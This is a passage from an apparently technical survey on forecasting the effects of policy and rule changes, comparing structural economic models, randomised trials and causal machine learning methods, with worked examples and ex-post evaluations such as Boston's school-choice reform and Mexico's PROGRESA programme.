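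Economists still disagree about what LaLonde's exercise proved. Heckman and Joseph Hotz showed in 1989 that checking models against data from before the programme began, when its effect must have been zero, could rule out some of the bad ones. Heckman writes that the models that passed came close to the trial's result, but Todd and Wolpin, who also favour structural modelling, write that a wide range of estimates remained.

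A structural model also needs assumptions about the shape of people's preferences and the distribution of factors the analyst can't observe. Researchers often choose these for ease of computation, and the data may be too weak to correct a bad choice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, methods that allow for weak data cannot put any upper limit on how sticky prices are in a standard model of inflation. For the years after 1979, they also can't establish whether the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more or less than inflation rose, which is directly relevant to the dispute over how much its policy changed around 1980.

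Defenders of structural models reply that researchers who run trials also rely on assumptions but leave them unstated. For example, if cautious people refuse to enter a trial's lottery, the trial measures the effect on bolder people. Heckman and Vytlacil add that researchers who use trials and natural experiments can make weak assumptions because they ask narrow questions, but need assumptions much like those of a structural model to forecast the effect of a new policy.

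That last point is the strongest for anyone forecasting a rule change. The government that uses its discount trial to predict the effect of a tax credit is assuming that people respond the same way to €1,000 off tuition and €1,000 off tax, whether or not it states this. The trial is good evidence for the 43% figure, but not for that assumption.

Todd and Wolpin describe two ways to combine these approaches. A researcher can test a structural model by fitting it to the control group alone and comparing its predictions for the treated group with what happened. Or she can fit the model to both groups, so that the trial helps to estimate preferences and the estimates are more precise. She can also do the first and then the second. Either way, the trial data must include the things that matter to people's decisions, such as family income, as well as who got the programme and what happened to them.

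### People at the margin

Another compromise is to use a little choice theory to work out whom a past policy affected. A natural experiment usually measures the *local average treatment effect*, the average effect on people who took part because of one particular change. A new policy may lead different people to take part.

Rank all young people by how reluctant they are to go to college, from $u = 0$ for the keenest to $u = 1$ for the most reluctant. If a share $p$ of them enrols, it consists of those with $u$ below $p$. Heckman and Vytlacil define the *marginal treatment effect*, $\text{MTE}(u)$, as the average effect of college on people at position $u$. Average earnings across the whole population are then

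$$E(Y \mid p) = E(Y_0) + \int_0^p \text{MTE}(u)\,du.$$

Suppose that college raises lifetime earnings by €40,000 for the keenest people, that the gain falls steadily to zero for the most reluctant, and that a past tuition cut raised enrolment from 30% to 40%. The average gain for the people who enrolled because of the cut was €26,000. If a new policy raises enrolment from 60% to 70%, the average gain for the people who enrol because of it will be €14,000. A forecaster who applies the €26,000 figure to the new policy will predict nearly twice the true benefit, even though the old study was sound.

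If tuition has varied enough over time and between places to produce enrolment rates across the whole range from 30% to 70%, the forecaster can avoid this error. She plots average earnings against the enrolment rate. The slope at each enrolment rate is the gain for people on the verge of enrolling at that rate. Adding up the slopes between 60% and 70% gives an increase of €1,400 per young person. Heckman and Vytlacil call this the *policy-relevant treatment effect*, the change in the average outcome when one policy replaces another. She doesn't need to know how people form their preferences or assume a particular formula for the curve. But for a policy that raises enrolment to 90%, she would have to guess the curve above 70%.

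This method assumes that a policy changes who goes to college but not what college does for them. If many more people graduate, employers may pay graduates less, in which case the old curve will be wrong. The method also assumes that a given change pushes everyone in the same direction. Moving a campus from one town to another violates this assumption because it attracts some people and puts off others, so the method fails.

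### Forecasting with policy surprises

Central banks often surprise people by departing from their rules. By Lucas's argument, the effects of these surprises usually help predict only the effects of further surprises. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) found conditions under which they can also help predict the effects of a new rule.

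Their main condition is that policy affects households and firms only through the path they expect the interest rate to take. If this holds, people respond the same way to an expected high rate next year whether it comes from a new rule or a one-off announcement. So a researcher who has measured the effects of enough different announcements can combine them to reproduce the expected path under the new rule, and so predict the rule's effects. She doesn't need to know the equations that describe the economy, or even the old rule.

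Suppose an oil shock raises inflation by 2 points this quarter and 1 point the next. The central bank's rule is to raise its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, so the rate is 3 points higher this quarter and 1.5 points higher the next. Past surprise rate changes show that an extra point on this quarter's rate lowers this quarter's inflation by 0.5 points. Past announcements show that an extra point on next quarter's rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points in both quarters, since firms look ahead when they set prices.

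The bank considers doubling its response to 3 points for each point of inflation. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the extra amounts by which the rate must rise in the two quarters. The new rule must hold in both:

$$3 + x_0 = 3\,(2 - 0.5x_0 - 0.5x_1), \qquad 1.5 + x_1 = 3\,(1 - 0.5x_1).$$

The second equation gives $x_1 = 0.6$, and then the first gives $x_0 = 0.84$.

An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, relies only on the effects of surprises. It uses one surprise to impose the new rule this quarter and another to impose it next quarter. This leaves the $x_1$ term out of the first equation, because nobody expects next quarter's increase.

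| | Interest rate, this quarter | Inflation, this quarter | Interest rate, next quarter | Inflation, next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | +3.00 | +2.00 | +1.50 | +1.00 |
| New rule, which everyone expects to last | +3.84 | +1.28 | +2.10 | +0.70 |
| New rule, imposed by two surprises | +4.20 | +1.40 | +2.10 | +0.70 |

In a small example of the Lucas critique, the older method predicts too much inflation this quarter because it leaves out the effect of people expecting the bank to stay tough.

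The main condition fails when people must guess at something they can't observe and the best guess depends on the central bank's rule, as it did for Lucas's sellers. The rule then affects them through more than the path of the interest rate. McKay and Wolf also assume that effects are proportional, so that an interest rate rise twice as large has twice the effect. Their method therefore suits changes in how a bank reacts to shocks, but not changes to the economy's long-run averages, such as a new inflation target.

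The method also needs evidence on many kinds of policy announcement. A rule that matters over 20 quarters requires 20 kinds, each with a different effect on the expected path of policy, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf used two, one with a short-lived effect on interest rates and one with a gradual effect, and looked for the mixture that came closest to satisfying the new rule. They tested this on an investment shock under five alternative policies. The mixture came close to satisfying four of them but not the fifth, which held the interest rate fixed.

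Martin Beraja has proposed a related method that needs less evidence about announcements but makes stronger assumptions about how the private sector works. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) documents a failure in the step that recovers the economy's structure from the data. Its example is a pair of models that explain people's behaviour differently but have the same reduced form. Such models fit data from the old regime equally well but may predict different outcomes under a new one.

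Under McKay and Wolf's conditions, a forecaster's choice of model matters less. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, shows that any two linear models that agree on the effects of policy shocks also agree on what would have happened under a different path of interest rates, as long as those effects don't change with policy. He estimates that if US interest rates had begun to rise in November 2021 instead of February 2022, inflation would have fallen further, but output would have shrunk more and for longer. This calculation treats the earlier rise as a series of surprises, which Wang considers credible only for moderate changes over short periods.

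None of this transfers easily to ballots or school lists, which have no history of small surprises to learn from.

### From a forecast to a decision

Even if the conditions hold, the measured effects contain error, and the error matters more once a government uses them to choose a policy. Suppose inflation is 1 point too high, and the best estimate is that each point on the interest rate lowers it by 0.5. Taking the estimate at face value, the bank should raise rates by 2 points. But suppose the true effect could easily be 0.25 or 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around the estimate. If the bank raises rates by $r$, its expected squared miss is

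$$(1 - 0.5r)^2 + (0.25r)^2.$$

This is smallest at $r = 1.6$, where it equals 0.20, compared with 0.25 at $r = 2$. A larger rise multiplies the error in the estimate, so the bank should choose a smaller rise than the estimate alone suggests. The economist William Brainard analysed this kind of problem in 1967.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, extend this reasoning to whole paths of interest rates. They compare the usual practice of treating point estimates of the economy's parameters as exact with a Bayesian rule that averages over the parameters' plausible values. In simulations based on US data, the Bayesian rule had the lower expected loss for between 95.1% and 99.9% of those values. The usual practice missed the best achievable result by a median of almost 8 times as much as the Bayesian rule when policy came as a series of surprises,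 and by 3 times as much when the central bank announced its path in advance.

They then asked what the Federal Reserve should have done at the start of 2006, using only the data available at the end of 2005. The Bayesian rule recommended raising rates at first and then partly reversing the rise, whether the policy came as surprises or as an announcement. When they used the point estimates instead, the recommended path differed in shape and even in sign between the two cases. The surprise version also required large surprises in several consecutive quarters, and people would be unlikely to keep being surprised.

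## What does causal machine learning add, and where does it stop?

An economist who builds a structural model uses theory to decide which quantities a reform will leave unchanged. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that look for such quantities in the data, or that determine whether the data are enough to identify them.

Most of these methods rest on the *structural causal model*. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it as a list of variables, each with an equation that calculates its value from its direct causes and from random influences outside the model. An *intervention* replaces one equation and keeps the others. Causal researchers call each equation a mechanism, a wider use of the word than Hurwicz's, which covers only rules.

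Suppose a tax office charges 20% of reported earnings and people report 90% of what they earn. One equation gives the share of earnings that people report, and a second multiplies that share by 0.20 to give receipts as a share of earnings. Having employers report all earnings directly replaces the first equation and raises receipts from 18% of earnings to 20%. Raising the tax rate replaces the second equation, but by Lucas's argument it may also change the share that people report.

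The assumption that one equation can change without the others is doubtful when the equations describe people. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that many methods for finding causes in data assume independent equations, which amounts to assuming that no agents took part in producing the data. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if it knew the consequences of its actions had changed, such as a firm that sets prices.

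The remedy is to make the rule a variable, $r$, that affects both behaviour and outcome:

$$a = f(t, r, u), \qquad y = r \times a.$$

Here $a$ is the share people report, $t$ is what they want, $u$ is random variation and $y$ is receipts as a share of earnings. A reform now changes only $r$, and both equations stay the same. The tax law supplies the second equation, but the forecaster still needs to know $f$ at the new rate.

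### Two countries with the same records

Pearl and Bareinboim call a question *identifiable* if any two models that satisfy the analyst's assumptions and produce the same data also give the same answer. We can therefore prove that a question is not identifiable by finding two such models that give different answers.

Suppose people in one country report 90% of their earnings whatever the tax rate, while people in another report 110% minus the rate. Both countries charge 20%, so people in both report 90%, and the tax records look the same. At a rate of 30%, the first country would collect 27% of earnings and the second 24%.

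The two countries produce the same data, so a learner trained on either one's records has to make the same forecast for both. Any forecast will be at least 1.5 points wrong in one of them, whether it comes from a straight line or a huge neural network. Only data from another tax rate, or an assumption from outside the data, can separate the two cases. The second-price auction records had the same gap, and the assumption that bidders maximize profit filled it.

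### Estimating effects under the present rules

Much of causal machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment on people who differ in many ways. Suppose the tax office sends reminder letters, mostly to people with irregular returns. *Double machine learning* uses the same background facts to fit two flexible predictors, one of who gets a letter and one of how much people report. It then checks whether people who got letters more often than predicted also reported more than predicted. A *causal forest* estimates how the effect varies across people by repeatedly splitting them into groups that seem to respond alike and averaging over many such splits.

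Both methods need records of everything that influenced both the letters and the reporting, unless the office sent the letters at random. They also need every kind of person to include some who got a letter and some who didn't, and one person's letter must not affect what another person reports. If these conditions hold, the methods can show that letters raise reporting by, say, 4 points on average and by 10 among the self-employed. But these are effects at a tax rate of 20%. The letter is another input to $f$, and $r$ never changed, so the effect at 30% is still unidentified.

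### Borrowing a result from another country

Pearl and Bareinboim's main subject is Bodalecia's problem. Suppose Albodora ran a randomised trial of its measure against underage drinking. The measure cut the share who drink by 2 points among younger teenagers and by 10 points among older ones. Younger teenagers make up 70% of the total in Albodora, so the average effect is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. In Bodalecia they make up only 40%. The *transport formula* combines the effects from the trial with the ages in the new population:

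$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The term $do(x)$ means that someone imposes the measure, $z$ is the age group, and the asterisk marks Bodalecia. The predicted effect there is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points.

Demographers have reweighted figures like this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a way to determine when the reweighting is valid. They draw a *selection variable* pointing at each equation that may differ between the two populations. This example has one, which points at age. Leaving out a second one that points at drinking means assuming that Albodorans and Bodalecians of the same age respond alike.

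The data may not show where these variables belong. Suppose neither country recorded ages, only reading scores, which rise with age but have no effect on drinking. Bodalecia's scores are higher, but the scores alone can't show why. If its teenagers are older, the forecast needs an adjustment. If the ages are the same and its schools teach reading earlier, the original forecast of 4.4 points is right, and reweighting by score would make it wrong.

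The formula lets Bodalecia learn from a country that has already tried the rules. For rules that nobody has tried, the selection variable is the rule itself, and it directly affects both behaviour and outcome. When a difference acts directly on the outcome, Pearl and Bareinboim estimate the effect from the new population's own records, which don't exist before a reform.

### Relations that stay fixed

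Another group of methods searches for relations that hold in every *environment*, meaning each place, period or experiment that supplied data. Suppose the tax office wants to predict household income from hours worked and the value of the family car. Hours affect income, and income affects the car's value.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced *invariant causal prediction*, which takes every subset of the predictors (hours, car, both and neither) and tests whether a single regression fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same spread of errors. It keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the tests have a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable kept is a true cause of income. The guarantee holds for any number of environments, but with only one, the method keeps no variables because even the empty subset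 passes.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example that fits our three variables. Measure each as a deviation from its average. Hours have variance $\sigma^2$, income equals hours plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and car value equals income plus noise with variance 1. The best prediction of income from both is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2 + 1}\,\text{hours} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\,\text{car}.$$

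These weights differ between an environment where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and one where it is 20. If the office uses hours alone, the best weight is 1 in both.

Ordinary training on the pooled data gives hours a weight of 0.06 and the car a weight of 0.94. On the old data, its average squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for hours alone. If a new law then leaves every household with the same car, the ordinary model predicts an income 0.6 units above average for a household whose hours are 10 units above average. The correct prediction is 10 units above average. An invariant predictor is less accurate under the old rules, but it keeps working after a reform like this one, which changes cars but not the link between hours and income.

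*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, searches for such predictors when the inputs are as complicated as the pixels of a photograph. Ideally, it finds a way of summarising the inputs such that the same final predictor is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimizes

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right],$$

where $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average error of the predictor $\Phi$ in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not reduce the error in any environment.

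For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a relation that stays the same across enough sufficiently different training environments also stays the same across all valid environments. With 10 inputs and a summary that keeps 5 independent combinations of them, the proof requires more than seven training environments. They could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear problems. In their simulations, invariant risk minimization (IRM) estimated the causal weights better than ordinary training, usually by orders of magnitude.

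*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) later showed that the practical version can miss the natural invariances even in very simple problems modelled on the original examples, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The penalty is a weak test because it only checks rescaling. A predictor that always returns zero passes, since rescaling zero gives zero. Arjovsky and colleagues knew of that case and relied on the error term to rule it out, but left open whether other bad predictors could pass.

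IRM can also find the right invariances and still select a poor predictor. Several predictors may be invariant, and IRM picks the one with the lowest training error, which may not perform best in other environments. A relation that is exactly invariant in a population can also appear to vary across environments in a finite sample. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) cites another theoretical analysis that links IRM's failures to the number of environments and the number of misleading features.

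Even a flawless version of these methods would not cover most of the reforms that concern us, because a new auction format or voting method changes the equation that determines the outcome. Peters and colleagues require that nothing has intervened on this equation. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise count an environment as valid only if the expected outcome, given its direct causes, is unchanged. They add that prediction becomes impossible if this equation can change arbitrarily.

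### Many places, one rule

Suppose the tax office now collects records from 50 regions that differ in age, wealth and industry but all charge 20%. People in every region report 90% of their earnings, so receipts are 18% of earnings everywhere. This relation passes every test of invariance, and adding regions makes it look more secure. But the records fit both of our hypothetical countries, because the tax rate, which the reform would change, is the same in every region.

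If some regions charged 30% and people there reported 80%, the forecaster could rule out the model in which the rate has no effect. She would still have to guess about other rates. Reporting might fall by one point for each point of tax, or by a ninth for every ten points. Both patterns fit the two observed rates exactly, but they give different forecasts of receipts as a share of earnings:

| Tax rate | Falls one point per point of tax | Falls by a ninth per ten points |
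|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| 70% | 28.0% | 35.0% |

The guess matters little between the two observed rates but a lot far outside them. The forecaster also needs to know why the rates differ. If regions with more evasion set higher rates to make up the lost revenue, she will blame the higher rates for evasion that was already there.

Unlike tax rates, auction formats and voting methods don't lie on a scale, so we can't interpolate or extrapolate from records of first-price and second-price auctions to an all-pay auction without a theory of bidding. Simulated economies can provide data on many more rules than history has, but the responses are only as realistic as the simulated people's behavior.

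### Treating a few people and treating everyone

A policy can also change the conditions people face without changing any law, because prices move when enough people take part. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) separates a treatment's *direct effect* on the person who gets it from its *indirect effect* on everyone else through prices.

Suppose a platform for freelancers tests a tool that lets each user work two more hours a week at \$20 an hour. In a randomised trial, those with the tool earn \$40 a week more than those without. If everyone gets it, freelancers will offer more hours, and the hourly rate will fall until clients buy the extra hours. Suppose the rate falls by \$0.25 for each extra hour per freelancer, and each \$1 off the rate costs a freelancer \$30 a week. The rate then drops by \$0.50, which costs each freelancer \$15 a week, so giving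 everyone the tool raises earnings by about \$25 a week each, not \$40.

A larger trial would not fix this, because even if half the freelancers had the tool, both halves would face the same lower rate and the difference between them would still be \$40. Munro and colleagues suggest making small random changes to the fees people pay, to measure how supply, demand and earnings respond to price. Their method assumes a large market in which people affect each other only through prices. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (2026) adds a third component for effects that spread locally.

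The correction can be very large. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) simulated a \$500 increase in college tuition subsidies, funded by a tax, in a model of the US economy of the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3% with wages held fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust, because people anticipated that more graduates would mean lower pay for graduates. If the same proportion applied to the €1,000 tax credit for graduates discussed earlier, enrolment would rise by about 0.3 points instead of 3.

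The smaller figure depends on what the simulated students expect to happen to wages. When they assumed wages would stay the same, the short-run response was much closer to the larger figure. A bigger subsidy of \$5,000 also led 0.3% of people to give up college while 2.5% took it up, which violates the assumption that a policy pushes everyone in the same direction. An analyst also couldn't use people whose choices did not change as a comparison group, because the policy changed their wages and taxes too.

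The best evidence comes from trials that vary the share of people treated. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied job-search help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share to treat (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who would be offered help. They found that after eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains did not last, and they arose partly because eligible job seekers who got no help did worse. The net benefit was very small. A trial that treated the same share in every market could have measured only the gap between those offered help and those not.

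### What an agent must know to cope with every change

The methods discussed so far concern what a forecaster can learn from data. Richens and Everitt asked instead what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions, without retraining, after any of a large set of changes.

One theorem in causal machine learning concerns an agent that makes a single decision to maximize a known payoff, where the best choice depends on how the world works. The theorem considers every change that sets or shifts a variable regardless of the other variables' values, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which change has happened. For almost all such problems, anyone who can see the best decision under every change can reconstruct the complete causal model of whatever affects the payoff.

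Suppose, for example, that an agent has to guess whether a crop will fail, and scores a point if it is right. It cannot see the field. With probability $q$ someone protects the crop, so it is certain to survive. Otherwise there is a drought, which kills the crop with a probability $p$ that we do not know. The best guess is "fail" as long as $(1-q)p$ is greater than one half. If the agent switches its guess at $q = 0.375$, then $0.625p = 0.5$, so $p$ must be 0.8. We can therefore work out how deadly drought is from the point at which the agent switches. The proof applies this idea to every variable in turn.

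If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to how far the decisions fall short of optimal, as long as that shortfall is small. Conversely, Richens and Everitt showed that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

The theorem implies that no agent can do well under every tax rate without knowing, in effect, how people respond to each one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. A larger network trained only on records from one regime is therefore not guaranteed to do well under the next.

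However, a model that has handled a few changes well has not necessarily learned the complete causal model, because the proof requires good decisions under all changes. Marschak's maxim also implies that a government doesn't need a complete model to forecast one reform.

The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect their environment, such as a forecast nobody acts on. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend beyond such decisions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports a related result for agents that pursue goals over time, but finds that an agent that seeks only immediate reward can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

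Finally, Richens and Everitt mention that changes in which variables exist and in who gets into the sample do not fit naturally into their framework. A reform that draws in new candidates or bidders can cause both.

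## When forecasts were checked after a rule change, which models did better?

The best-documented forecast of a rule change, for Boston's public schools, was inaccurate because it relied on a wrong guess about who would take part. Until 2013 the city had three zones, and a family could rank any school in its own zone or within a mile of home, plus a few citywide schools. For 2014 the city replaced the zones with a separate list for each address, made up of schools within a mile, the nearest schools with good test results and a few others. The average applicant for K1, the optional year before compulsory schooling, kept 9 of their earlier options, lost 16 and gained 2 or 3.

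Boston assigned school places by deferred acceptance both before and after the reform, so analysts there, unlike those in Barcelona, could treat the rankings families submitted before the reform as their true preferences.

At the mayor's request, the economist Parag Pathak and the operations researcher Peng Shi forecast the effects of several plans, and their report helped the city choose one. They then published updated forecasts before any family had applied under the new plan, so they could not adjust them to fit the outcome. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) compared these forecasts with what happened.

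They forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods: a child's chance of getting a school in the top two test tiers if the family ranked all such schools first, the average walking distance to the assigned school, and the number of children left without a place. Their main model was a *multinomial logit*. It gives each school $j$ a score $v_j$ for each child, based on distance, siblings, test results, the racial mix of the school and a constant for the school's general appeal. The probability that the family ranks school $j$ first is

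$$\frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}.$$

In the 2013 estimates, having an older sibling at a school adds 2.1 to the school's score. This multiplies the odds that a family prefers that school to an otherwise identical one by about eight.

The rival was a heuristic that needed no estimation. It assumes that every family puts the child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then schools in better test tiers, and breaks ties by distance. (For children learning English, special programmes come before test tiers.)

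The table shows each forecast's combined error across all 14 neighbourhoods, with large misses counting for more. K2 is the first compulsory year.

| Outcome and grade | Heuristic | Logit | Heuristic, given the actual applicants | Logit, given the actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to good schools, K1 (points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| Access to good schools, K2 (points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
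| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

The two middle columns show the published forecasts. The logit was clearly more accurate in K1, but in K2 it was less accurate on two of the three outcomes. Pathak and Shi had predicted that the logit would be more accurate in both grades, because when they used 2012 data to forecast 2013, a year with no reform, its error for K2 access was 5 points and the heuristic's was 31.

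The last two columns show the forecasts rerun with the children who actually applied in 2014. The logit now did best on all six measures, though only narrowly on children without a place. The heuristic's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22 points with the correct applicants, because two mistakes had cancelled out in the original forecast.

Two further experiments separated the effect of preferences from that of applicant numbers. When Pathak and Shi refitted the logit to families' 2014 choices, its errors hardly changed. They also combined families' actual 2014 choices with the forecast number of applicants. The error for K1 children without a place was 22, the same as in the original forecast, so knowing families' preferences perfectly would not have reduced it.

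This is good evidence for policy invariance, but the test was fairly mild. About 90% of the schools that families ranked in their top five in 2014 had been open to them under the old plan. The model mostly had to predict what families would choose once some schools were removed from their lists, and the method of assigning places stayed the same.

The errors were still large enough to affect the decision. Nobody can observe how the rejected plans would have worked, so Pathak and Shi used the logit refitted to 2014 choices and applicants as a reference. They compared eight plans in pairs, including the old zones. The logit with 2013 data ranked the wrong plan higher in 16% of comparisons and the heuristic in 32%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the actual 2014 applicants, the logit's error rate fell to 5%. In the Allston-Brighton neighbourhood, the 2013 logit forecast that K1 children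 would have a 96% chance of a good school under the plan the city adopted, slightly better than under four of the rejected plans. The reference estimate was 78% under the adopted plan and 86% to 87% under those four.

### A subsidy forecast from families who never received it

Unlike Boston's reform, which changed people's options, Mexico's PROGRESA programme changed what people gained from one option by paying poor rural families whose children attended school at least 85% of the time. The payments were worth about two thirds of what a child labourer could earn. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group.

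In 2006 Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a structural model on this experiment. They fitted it to families who were not receiving payments, then forecast school attendance in the paid villages in 1998. This method works because an unpaid family can face the same choice as a paid one. Suppose parents earn 12,000 pesos a year, their daughter could earn 3,000, and the programme offers 2,000 if she goes to school. The family will have 14,000 pesos if she studies and 15,000 if she works. An unpaid family has the same two options if the parents earn 14,000 and the daughter could earn only 1,000. Differences in income and children's wages among unpaid families can therefore be used to predict how families would respond to a subsidy.

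Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, repeated the forecast with five standard algorithms, ranging from a single decision tree to AdaBoost, which combines many weak predictors. The average error in attendance rates across eight overlapping groups of children was between 2.15 and 2.54 percentage points for the algorithms, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much for this kind of policy.

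The ranking of the models depends on two small groups, 66 girls and 96 boys aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The structural model missed their attendance rates by 7 and 8 points, but rates in groups this small have a standard error of 5 or 6 points from chance alone. In the other six groups, the structural model's average error was 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 for the algorithms. The comparison is also uneven because Chen kept some children whom Todd and Wolpin had dropped.

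The training data covered only the control villages and the programme villages before payments began, so they contained no examples of the policy. They did reflect nearly everything else that affected attendance in 1998, because they included the programme villages a year earlier and the control villages in 1998, and random assignment had made the two groups alike on average. In Chen's sample, a forecaster who assumed the payments would have no effect and used the control villages' 1998 attendance rates would have missed by only 5.3 points on average.

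An algorithm can do well on such a test without any information about subsidies. Chen's inputs included parents' income but not what a child could earn. The single decision tree did not use income, so it could not respond to the payments, yet its average error of 2.53 points was lower than the structural model's. One reason is that it overstated teenage girls' attendance without payments by 4 to 7 points, and the payments then raised their actual attendance towards its forecast.

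A government considering a subsidy wants to know how much it will change attendance. We can calculate this from the rates Chen reports by taking the 1998 gap between programme and control villages and subtracting the 1997 gap, from before anyone was paid. The table gives these effects for children aged 12 to 15, in percentage points. The actual effects differ between rows because the samples differ.

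| Model | Girls, predicted effect | Girls, actual effect | Boys, predicted effect | Boys, actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | +12.9 | +10.3 | +9.1 | +3.1 |
| Single decision tree | −0.2 | +5.3 | −10.5 | −0.3 |
| AdaBoost | +0.4 | +5.3 | −4.8 | −0.3 |

The tree's predicted effects reflect only differences in the ages and school records of the children in each group. The structural model correctly predicted a large rise for girls, but the rise it predicted for boys was probably too large. Each actual effect has a standard error of at least 5 to 7 points, so we can't tell from these figures how accurate the structural model was. They do show that the algorithms' low average errors did not come from predicting the payments' effects.

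Chen also simulated families year by year from the parents' marriage, which requires forecasting income, births and failed school years as well as attendance. For the 1997 control group, the structural model's average error was 5.0 points, and the algorithms' ranged from 5.3 to 12.8. Chen reports similar results for two other groups, but the structural model's figures for those groups are identical to its one-year figures, which looks like a copying mistake.

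Liang (2025) describes another comparison in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. Gechter and colleagues found in 2019 that structural models gave better recommendations about cash transfers in new contexts than black-box methods did. The two results are compatible. Chen's forecast stayed within one country, one year and one randomised population, where an algorithm could rely on the control villages, but a government planning a programme elsewhere has no such villages.

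### What happens when the choices themselves are new

The PROGRESA result raises the question of when a flexible algorithm loses its advantage. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) studied this with experiments in which people say what guaranteed sum they would accept in place of a lottery. Using answers from 44 groups of subjects, they compared two black-box algorithms with two economic theories, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for people misjudging probabilities.

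When the models were trained and tested on the same group, both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than that of a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

They then fitted each model to one group, $A$, and tested it on another, $B$. The *transfer error* is the model's average error on $B$. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also divided it by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to $B$ directly:

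$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{e(\text{model fitted to } A,\ B)}{\min_{m}\, e(m \text{ fitted to } B,\ B)}.$$

A value of 1 means the model did as well as if it had been given the new group's answers, and a value of 2 means its error was twice as large. A related measure, *transfer deterioration*, divides a model's error by the same model's error after refitting, which shows how much a forecaster would gain by collecting new data.

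The 44 groups form 1,892 pairs of a training group and a different test group. Across the middle 90% of these pairs, prospect theory's normalised error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The forest often transferred well, but its bad cases were much worse than prospect theory's. If a new group is another random draw from the same source as the 44, its result will fall within these ranges at least 81% of the time.

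The gap almost disappeared in a set of 30 groups from different countries who had faced nearly identical lotteries. So differences between people hurt the theories and the algorithms about equally, and the algorithms fell behind when the lotteries were different. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the reason with a lottery that pays \$10 or nothing with equal chance, which someone values at \$3. A decision tree trained on this single answer predicts \$3 for every lottery. Expected utility with the utility function $z^a$ requires

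$$10 \times 0.5^{1/a} = 3,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.58$. Now take a lottery that pays \$20 with a chance of one in ten and \$10 otherwise, and suppose that people value it at \$11. The theory predicts

$$\left(0.1 \times 20^{a} + 0.9 \times 10^{a}\right)^{1/a} \approx 10.87,$$

while the tree still predicts \$3, less than the smallest prize.

The same thing happened in the real data. Three of the groups had faced lotteries in which the pair of prizes was always the same and only the probabilities varied. When the researchers trained the models on one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for all other training groups. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

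Similarly, the model of Microsoft's advertisers as gradual learners predicted better than machine learning only when bids shifted. Both results suggest that theory helps most when people face choices that the old data do not cover, as they do after many reforms. But neither experiment involved a rule change, and Andrews and colleagues point out that data from before and after a reform are unlikely to satisfy their assumption that the groups are interchangeable.

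### Mergers

Competition authorities rely on such forecasts when they decide whether to allow a merger. A merger leaves products and customers as they were, but one owner now sets prices that two rivals used to set. In a *merger simulation*, an analyst estimates how customers respond to prices, infers each firm's costs from the price it charges, and then solves for the prices a joint owner would choose.

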